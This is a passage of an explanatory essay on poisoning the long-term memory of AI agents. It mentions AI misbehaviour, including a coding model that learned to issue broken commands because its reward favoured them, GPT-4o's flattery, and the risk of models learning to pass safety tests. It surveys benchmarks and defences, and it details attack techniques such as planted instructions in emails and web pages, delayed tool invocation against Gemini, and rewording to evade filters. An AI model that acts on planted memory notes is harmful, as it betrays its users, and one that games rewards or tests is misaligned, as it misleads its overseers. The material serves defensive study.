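2. The agent's standing instructions ask it to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies.
3. The software summarises a session when it ends or becomes too long for the model to read at once.
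4. The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

The software then stores the note, often with an embedding that represents its meaning. In a later session, it compares the user's request with the stored notes and gives the model the most similar ones. Some agents skip this search and load their memory at the start of every session. Either way, the old notes are in the model's context when it answers or acts.

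Suppose a user asks an agent which nearby libraries have a scanner. One web page wrongly lists the Elm Street library's Friday closing time as 3 p.m. When the session ends, the agent saves a summary: "Elm Street library has a scanner. Closes at 3 p.m. on Fridays." It doesn't record where the closing time came from. Three weeks later, the user asks for a plan for Friday's errands, including some scanning. The agent's search finds the note because it resembles the request, so the agent schedules the library for 2 p.m. and the user rushes through lunch unnecessarily.

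The mistake could have ended at any of three points. The agent might not have saved the closing time, the search might have returned other notes, or the agent might have checked the library's website. So the chance that a false note affects a later task is

P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If these are 90%, 50% and 20%, the note affects 9% of later tasks. A researcher could report any of these four numbers as the attack's success rate.

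Published studies use the same terms for different measures. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent writes the note, and their "retrieval success rate" is the share of written notes that later change the agent's behaviour. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the agent obeys the harmful text in the session where it first reads it. Its "retrieval success rate" measures only how often the note turns up in later sessions.

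Early attacks needed more access than an attacker gets by publishing a web page. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planted entries worked at least 80% of the time while making up less than 0.1% of the store. In MINJA (2025), the attacker only sent requests to the agent, which then saved the harmful records itself. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a 76.8% success rate for MINJA. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that a stranger can rarely write to someone's memory store or talk to their agent. Their paper and the other main studies of 2026 assume that the attacker can only leave text where the agent will read it.

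### MPBench: agents that save and reread more

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task with files, email, a calendar or other tools, and some of the material it reads contains a harmful statement. An AI model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the statement or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the researchers start a new session with a related request and check whether the statement affects what the agent does.

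The researchers tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same language model. The next table gives the share of cases in which the agent wrote the note and the share in which it also acted on it later. The second figure is the product of the two published rates.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw, wrote | OpenClaw, wrote and acted | HERMES, wrote | HERMES, wrote and acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
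| Direct instruction to save something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary will keep it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Task that the agent saves as a harmful skill | – | – | 58% | 36% |

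OpenClaw can't save skills, so the last attack doesn't apply to it. On average, HERMES wrote the note about twice as often as OpenClaw (67% versus 34%). It was also more likely to act on a note it had written, so it both wrote and acted on the note about eight times as often (43% versus 5%).

HERMES's instructions encourage it to save more, and it starts summarising its memory at just 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads old notes only when it decides to search for them. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit.

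The explanation is plausible, but two agents are too few to show how much each design choice matters. All the tests used one language model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the researchers gave the agent the harmful text directly, labelled as untrusted outside data, so the rates may differ for agents that fetch their own material.

### MemoryDojo: one bad note over many sessions

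Yang and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed its memory system. They built 155 task sequences involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the main tests, one tool result in the first session contained a harmful instruction, and the attacker did nothing afterwards. The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Sequences where the system wrote the note | Later tasks where it retrieved the note | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
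|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the five systems almost always wrote at least part of the note, so the differences among them came mainly from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the original text but searches a set of short facts extracted from it. In one inspected banking sequence, it stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned omitted it. When a system retrieved the note, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time (14% with Mem0).

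The researchers then had an AI model repeatedly reword the instruction to suit each memory system. This increased the share of affected later tasks by about 2 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta. With the new wording, the agent acted on the instruction more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read it, so a security test that stopped after one session would have understated the danger.

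Harmful notes also multiplied. If an agent acts on a note, the record of that session may contain the same instruction, which the system then saves again. With the original wording, such copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the retrievals that returned harmful material, and in 37% to 63% with the new wording. Deleting the first note would not have removed them.

A memory full of harmless notes offers some protection, because the search may return them instead of the harmful one. In 31 of the sequences, the agent began with a history of about 48 harmless conversations. The harmful note then affected at most about 5% of later tasks with any system, and none with Letta. But with Memora it still affected at least one task in 45% of the runs, so many users could eventually be affected even when the rate per task is low.

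The same tests give some evidence of a trade-off between how useful a memory is and how well it resists harmful notes. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about the harmless conversations correctly (77% and 75%), but they also retrieved the harmful note most often, in 38% and 44% of later tasks. This fits Dash and colleagues' conclusion and resembles the trade-off that Biggio and colleagues described for face templates. Graphiti is a partial exception. It answered 70% of the questions correctly but retrieved the harmful note in only 5% of tasks.

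### Assistants that read email

Torres and colleagues adapted five research systems with long-term memory into office assistants and ran each on four language models. The assistants first processed a simulated work week of emails, meetings and calendar events. The researchers then sent them harmful messages in 16 scenarios. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

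The assistants wrote about 98% of the harmful notes to memory and acted on about 60%. ExpeL was the least vulnerable system, acting on 28% to 63% depending on the language model. It stores records of past attempts, and the researchers think the models treated these as examples to consider rather than established facts.

The 60% is much higher than the rates in MemoryDojo, partly because Torres and colleagues followed each attack with the kind of request it targeted, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including those for which the note was irrelevant.

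An agent's performance on ordinary tasks does not reveal the problem. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents scored 91% to 97% on tasks with clean memories, but harmful memories steered 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than notes from user messages.

### Attempts against real products

Companies have already tried to plant notes in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in emails for 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses. The links were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, not a criminal group.

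Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Copilot users can view and delete their saved memories.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack on the memories that Google's assistant Gemini saves about its users. Gemini generally didn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, so the attack began with a document but delayed the use of the memory tool until later in the conversation. A check that applies only while the agent is reading the document can miss that later use.

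Researchers at Cisco attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps its notes in files on the user's computer. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative. The researchers overwrote the files through a malicious software package that the user had agreed to install. Claude Code then recommended storing a secret key in a project's shared code, without warning of the risk.

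In this case a program changed the files directly, so a better rule for what the agent saves wouldn't have helped. In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting these memories in the system prompt, which gives them less authority but doesn't stop a malicious program from altering them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including programs the user runs, and that users must check the packages they install. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warned in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that a single poisoned memory could spread to other users and to an agent's helper agents.

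### Why filters miss some harmful memories

Many developers filter what their agents read for malicious instructions, such as an order to ignore the user. A false fact contains no instruction for these filters to catch, and the wrong closing time in the library example looks just like a correct one.

Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to judge each text. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or other recognisable patterns, but only 43% of the false facts, invented records and harmful skills. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining a smaller filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of the subtler attacks from 18% to 47%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

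Detection also depends on how an attack is worded. Torres and colleagues wrote each of their attacks both as a command and as a polite request or statement of fact. PromptArmor, running on ChatGPT, caught 85% of the commands and 6% of the other versions.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested false facts alone. For each of 120 questions from a standard test of long-term memory, the experiment added three false statements, written as ordinary conversation, to the memory. One statement gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's Spotify account. The 360 false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory but cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. A filter that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests blocked none of the false statements.

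The filter could spot the wrong number of playlists only if it had the right one, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi therefore argues that better filters of this kind won't solve the problem. The attacker in the experiment had a large advantage, though, because they knew which questions the agent would face and worded the statements to match.

### Using the source of a note

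A memory system can record whether each note came from the user, a web page, an email or another agent. It should do this when it writes the note, because the agent's own summary can erase the origin, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out. The wording of a note is a poor substitute for its source. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, confident false statements earned high trust when the system judged them by content. The method proposed there takes the lower of two ratings:

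trust in a note = min(trust in its source, trust in its content)

A confident claim from an unknown website might score 0.9 for content but 0.2 for source, so its overall rating is 0.2. Any notes the agent derives from that claim also get the low source rating.

Labels fail if the source is misleading. The links that Microsoft found send a request to the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a simple label would give it the highest trust.

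A memory system also needs a rule for how much the labels count. Karunanidhi tested a system that ranks notes by adding points for similarity to the question and for a trusted source. With the default settings, a false note from an untrusted source could outrank a note from a trusted source if its similarity score was more than 0.175 higher. The false notes gained 0.32 from being worded like the questions, so the labels had no measurable effect.

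Karunanidhi then gave the source more weight. An untrusted note now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45. To make up the loss, it needed a lead in similarity of

0.245 / 0.45 = 0.54

Few notes, true or false, had such a lead. In a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless but the answers came from trusted sources, accuracy under attack rose from 32% to 70%. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%. An agent that learns mainly from web pages would be in the second situation. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted notes instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built such a system.

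### Checking notes before saving and before use

The defence by Torres and colleagues, AM-Sentry, considers both the source and the kind of information. In its middle setting, an AI model rates each possible note, and a formula calculates

risk = type × (1 − origin)

A note's type is scored 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Its origin is scored 1 for something the user said and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The system rejects notes with a risk of 0.6 or more and notes it rates as useless or unreliable.

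An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. A colleague's supposed new address in the same email has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the formula would let through the researchers' own example of a dangerous message if the model rated the address as useful. A false fact always has a risk of zero. This may help explain why the middle setting still stored 70% to 84% of the harmful notes when it ran on Google's Gemini model.

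The strictest setting uses seven ratings, including whether a note could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other notes. A second AI model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. Under this setting, an average of 15% of the harmful notes were still stored with three of the four language models, and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding a second check when the agent retrieves a note reduced the share of attacks that worked from start to finish to below 12% for the three models and 20% for Llama.

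The assistants lost little usefulness. On most models, the stricter checks lowered A-MEM's score by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones. However, the questions came from the researchers' own simulated work week, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could reword a message until a copy of AM-Sentry accepted it.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the harm other defences do when nobody is attacking. The tests used five long conversations, with 255 questions about them in each round. An AI check on messages before they were saved blocked 9 of 2,250. A check at retrieval dropped only 2.2% of the notes it judged, but each question drew on ten notes, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped notes found only two whose content justified removing them.

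None of the defences measurably lowered accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. A source check had no downside in the test, but only because every message counted as coming from the user, so the check had nothing to block. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the check would affect an agent that reads the web.

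### Confirmation, expiry and deletion

A system can also ask users to review a note before saving it, as one described by Lin and colleagues does. The request must show exactly what the agent will save. In MPBench, the attacks that most often got into OpenClaw's memory were instructions that waited for the user to agree to something, so an ordinary "yes" is weak evidence of consent. Users also need to know whether the note is true. They can probably correct a wrong count of their own playlists, but may approve a wrong closing time for a library.

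Expiry dates limit how long a bad note can do harm, but they also remove good notes. In MemoryDojo's longer sequences, the harmful note's influence faded in four of the five systems even without an expiry date. In Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in view, the note still affected about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. An expiry date would end this only if copies of the note kept the original's date. Lin and colleagues warn that systems that keep the most-used notes may preserve a harmful one because the agent keeps using it.

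To delete a false statement completely, the system has to find every note derived from it. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing 1% of the messages in a conversation also deleted every note that the agent might have based on them. The resulting loss depended on how much text the agent had summarised at a time.

| Each summary covered | Derived notes lost | Answer score before deletion | Answer score after deletion |
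|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four messages | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

A summary of a whole session depends on many messages, so one bad message makes the entire summary suspect. Mistakes are much easier to remove when summaries are shorter.

If nobody can trace which notes the agent derived from the false one, operators can restore a copy of the memory saved before the false note was written. This removes the false note and every note derived from it, but it also discards useful things the agent has learned since, as rolling back a model does. Neither deleting notes nor restoring an earlier copy can recall an email that the agent has already sent.

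## Where the AI systems differ from the voice template

Voice templates, model weights and agent memories can all change because of an input the system should have rejected. But it is harder to say which inputs a system should reject when they are votes or web pages instead of voices.

| | Voice template | Phone's face template | Weights trained on live use | Weights trained on votes | Agent memory |
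|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the input | Matching software | Matching software, sometimes after a passcode | The user | The user, then the developer who selects the votes | The agent or its summarising software |
| What the test asks | Is this the customer? | Is this the owner? | Was this suggestion useful? | Was this answer good? | Is this worth remembering? |
| Could a fact settle it? | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing the code | For factual answers, but not for matters of taste | Often, but the fact may change |
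| Accepted inputs needed for harm | Five did serious harm in PICASSO | One to about ten in simulations | Unknown | 100 to 200 in experiments on small models | One |
| Who is affected | One customer | One owner | Every user | Every user | Usually one user |
| Harm without an attacker | If another person gets in by chance | If another person gets in by chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to undo it | Re-enrolment | Re-enrolment | Rollback or retraining | Rollback or retraining | Deletion or rollback |

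### What the acceptance test asks

A voice system's acceptance test has a right answer, because the caller either is the customer or isn't. The system may not have the answer, but a PIN provides evidence of it, and researchers who know who was speaking can count the false acceptances.

Unlike a caller to a voice verification system, a programmer who accepts a suggestion from Cursor isn't claiming an identity. If the suggestion contains a bug, the record that the programmer accepted it is still accurate. The mistake is to treat acceptance as proof that the code is good. Similarly, the votes that may have helped make GPT-4o flatter users were sincere.

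Later events can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, code may pass or fail its tests, and an edit that survives for months was probably acceptable. A developer can also check a factual answer against a reliable source, but has no such source for judging whether a poem deserved a thumbs-up.

A note in an agent's memory is often either true or false, and a true note can become false. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document containing a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, uses them for an invoice on 13 July, and sends the payment to an obsolete account. Voice templates don't have this problem, because an old recording may represent the customer poorly but is still a recording of that customer.

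The systems also differ in who applies the test. An agent may see its old notes when it decides what to add, so its memory can influence its own updates, as a voice template does in unsupervised adaptation. Cursor's users partly break this loop because they judge the suggestions, but they can judge only those the model shows them. If Tab learns to withhold a useful kind of suggestion, users can't correct the mistake by accepting it, much as a voice system learns nothing from customers it refuses.

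### One accepted input or many

Averaging limits how much any single recording can change a voice template, but nothing similar limits the influence of a single note in an agent's memory. The search returns individual notes, so one note among 10,000 can determine what the agent does if it fits the request best. A memory is therefore like a system that compares a face with the closest stored sample. The Oxford attack often defeated such systems with one accepted sample. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, agents saved the planted content in 84% of cases, and in 50% of all cases it caused the intended harm in a later session.

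Weights are somewhere in between. Each training step averages over many examples, but few of them may concern the subject of an attack.

A corrupted voice template harms one customer, while a fault in shared weights can reach anyone who uses the model. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a fault that affected one request in a million would occur about 400 times a day. But more people can notice a fault in shared weights. OpenAI could see within days that GPT-4o was misbehaving, whereas only one person is likely to notice a false note in a personal assistant's memory, and that person may never read it.

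### Harm without an attacker

Impostor speech gets into a voice template only if someone other than the enrolled speaker calls, though that person may mean no harm. AI systems can learn harmful behaviour without any outsider. Composer, for example, learned to issue broken commands because its reward favoured them.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's memory can also make it less safe when every message it has read is genuine. In one example, an office assistant reads two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It saves a summary that gives the range for European staff as £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which nobody has authorised.

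To separate the effect of memory from changes in the work itself, the researchers saved copies of each agent's memory at different ages and tested every copy with the same harmless requests, without letting the agent save anything new. They also ran the office assistants without memory. They attributed an unsafe response to memory only if the response was safe without memory and the unsafe one could be traced to a retrieved note. For agents such as OpenClaw, they planted dummy credentials and checked whether the agent exposed them.

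In both kinds of agent, violations caused by memory became more common as the memory grew. Shuffling the order of earlier tasks made little difference, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Many of the test requests had already caused violations in a pilot run, so the measured rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

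When the researchers ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company heading for collapse, violations mounted even without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Someone who tested only the assistant with memory might have blamed memory for all the violations.

### Undoing the damage

A model's weights cannot be re-enrolled as a voice template can, because no single person can supply a fresh, correct version of what the model should have learned. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document from stored text, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* likewise describes changes to memories and instructions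 as reversible, easy to inspect and needing comparatively few resources.

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents carry out such repairs, using 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. Whenever an agent had saved the harmful content, they asked it in neutral terms to repair its memory, without identifying the bad note. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86% of these cases, but in only 56% did they also keep all the good memories they were supposed to keep.

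Results varied widely between combinations. With the memory system A-MEM and the language model GPT-5.5, OpenClaw made a clean repair in 93% of cases and HERMES in 24%. A user who could point to the false note would presumably get better results. Even so, an agent may have trouble deleting a note without damaging something else, although text is easy to delete in principle.

If the developer has kept an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o, the weights are easier to restore than the Oxford essay's contrast suggests. However, a rollback also discards any useful later training.

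### The closest and the furthest case

A memory kept for one user is the AI case most like a voice template. Each belongs to one person, who can often supply the correct information, and clearing either affects nobody else. A system can also record whether a note in the memory came from the user or a stranger, which is similar to checking a caller's identity. Weights shared by millions of people are the least like a voice template, because no single owner can decide what they should contain and a correction made for one user changes the model for everyone.

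One might object that the mechanisms suggest the opposite ranking. An averaged voice template is a set of numbers that shifts a little with each accepted recording, much as a model's weights shift with training. A note in an AI system's memory is a readable sentence, and a single note can be enough to cause harm. On this view, the speech experiments should be a better guide to how far honest data will dilute an attack on weights than an attack on memory.

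The objection is partly right about the mechanism. A recording moves an averaged template by a known fraction of a measurable distance, but the effect of a training example depends on everything else the network has learned, so the template formulas apply only loosely to networks. Some templates, however, store separate samples instead of an average. The system searches them for the closest sample, so they work more like a memory.

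For someone deciding how to protect a system, it matters more who is harmed by a wrongly accepted input, who might notice it and who can correct it. On those points, the personal memory is clearly closer to the voice template. But the ranking could change with the product. A memory shared by a whole company would lose most of the resemblance, while weights adjusted separately for each user would change in small numerical steps and also have a single owner. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects that if models develop through individual use, there will be at least as many models as users.

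### Which safeguards carry over

Some voice systems set a stricter standard for learning from a call than for granting access. An agent can do the same by using a web page to answer a question without saving anything from it. Being stricter about saving makes sense because strict filters on everything an agent reads can badly impair its work. Bhowmik cites a test of defences against hidden instructions in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

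Bhowmik's experiment suggests that checking a note when the agent saves it works better than checking it when the agent retrieves it. The check before saving used the whole message and information about who wrote it. The check at retrieval used only a short note without its context, ran again each time a question brought the note up, and rejected harmless material more than five times as often. The two checks used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

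A stricter threshold works only if more trustworthy inputs get higher scores. Voice match scores meet this condition reasonably well for ordinary impostors, but an agent's ratings of how useful a note would be do not, because a false note can look as useful as a true one.

Leaving doubtful examples out of live training can also backfire, as it did with Composer's broken commands. A model trained by reward can learn to produce whatever escapes a penalty, whereas a caller's voice doesn't change in response to what the bank's system ignores. The rule for leaving out examples therefore has to be one the model can't exploit.

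The second safeguard, an untouched original, is easiest to apply to weights. A developer can keep every released version and put old and new versions through the same tests. The tests have to compare behaviour, because the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect. An agent's memory usually starts empty, so it has no enrolment to return to. The developer can instead use the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues and run the same request with and without the memory. If the agent sends a confidential file to an outsider only when it has its memory, a note in the memory is probably responsible.

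Running every request twice would roughly double the computation, so an operator might do it only before actions that are hard to reverse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent answers. In two tests on new requests, it caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations. Those figures don't count false alarms, which would determine how practical the monitor is.

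Outside confirmation improved accuracy the most in the speech experiments, but it is hard to reproduce for AI systems. The closest equivalent to a PIN for an AI system's memory is a reliable record of where each note came from. Lin and colleagues point out that anything an agent observes can influence what it stores, so the record has to cover web pages and tool results as well as explicit requests to remember something.

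An agent's summary can hide a note's origin, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes two other ways this can happen. The agent may copy a stranger's claim into a trusted tool, such as the user's calendar, and later read it back as if the tool were the source. Or an attacker may repeat the claim in several places so that it seems independently confirmed. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that judging notes only by their content or by how the agent derived them can't reliably stop these tricks. A claim from an untrusted source should gain authority only through confirmation that an attacker can't fake by creating more sources.

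Even a perfect record of who made a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. Votes have the same limitation, since genuine users can still vote for flattering answers. For code, running tests gives better evidence that a suggestion works than knowing who accepted it.

Detecting steady one-way change carries over least well. Training is supposed to push a model steadily in one direction, so the pattern that Lovisotto and colleagues' detector looks for isn't suspicious in itself. A developer can instead track particular behaviours over many versions, as Cursor did when it noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, but this requires choosing the right behaviours to measure. In an agent's memory, a single note can cause harm, so a detector that needs two samples may catch it too late. It could still catch a series of notes that all recommend the same company.

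### How long a test result stays valid

A safety test of a fixed model remains valid until the developer replaces the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if the model keeps learning, the result has a "half-life", because every interaction may change what the evaluators measured. Its essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software during testing. After release, users push back against its refusals, many for legitimate reasons such as testing their own company's security. If the model learns from what satisfies them, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.

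An invented calculation shows why the pace of updates matters. Suppose each update has a probability q of changing the tested behaviour enough to make the result invalid. After n updates,

chance that the result still holds = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, this chance falls to one half after 69 updates. That takes about two weeks for a model that changes every five hours, as Composer did, and 17 years for one that changes every three months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a quarterly update usually changes a model much more than an update made every five hours, and so has a higher q.

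One remedy is to repeat the tests before releasing each version, as Cursor did with Composer. But the Oxford essay warns that a model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the evaluators' sessions out of the training data. Repeated tests also miss problems they don't measure, as OpenAI found with flattery.

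The essay treats memory separately because it leaves the weights unchanged. The experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues show that test results can still go out of date. An agent that handles a request safely with an empty memory may handle it badly six months later with the same weights. Self-updating voice verification has the same problem, because scores drift as speaker models adapt.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers could keep logs of what a model learns and separate the parts that learn from those that keep it safe. It also suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may drift before someone must evaluate it again, or monitor it continuously. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit for a voice template can simply be a distance, but nobody has established what distance would be safe for a model's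 weights.

Wilf-Townsend considers how such models would affect the law. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, on the assumption that this amount indicates what a model can do. That assumption is weaker if a model can gain abilities after its release.

Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes sure its model doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's everyday use then gradually causes it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be much less able than the developer to detect or prevent it. This is less of a problem in voice verification, because the caller supplies the speech but the bank and its supplier control how the system learns from it.

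Both analyses were mainly about the future. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as a person does. He mentioned Cursor's Tab as a more limited example. The Oxford essay, published in January 2026, described such learning as still fairly distant for the leading models.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already has a rule for "high-risk" systems that keep learning. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, so the two rules address both accidental and deliberate corruption.

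Article 15 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted a law that set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption doesn't specify whether what a system learns counts as a change in its design.

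Article 15 also won't cover ordinary voice verification. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists unlocking a smartphone and calling a bank's customer service among the uses outside the high-risk category for biometrics. A general coding assistant isn't on the high-risk list either, unless its maker intends it for a listed use.

For the systems it does cover, the Act only partly deals with test results going out of date. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change that a system learns doesn't count as one if the provider determined it in advance and documented it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered the change.

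Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments left this rule unchanged. Certificates from outside assessors can last up to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products. A system that changed every five hours would go through about 7,000 versions in four years. An assessor that finds the system no longer meets the requirements must act, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but someone has to notice the change first.

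A provider can determine more in advance about a voice template than about a model's weights. It can specify the template's update rule, the update threshold and how far the template may move. For weights, it can specify the training procedure but not what users will teach the model. It could still promise to keep certain measured behaviours within stated limits, much as the Oxford essay proposes.

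The Act doesn't settle whether such a promise would be enough. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the assessment rules apply to medical devices that keep learning. Technical standards could provide more detail, but most don't exist yet. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).
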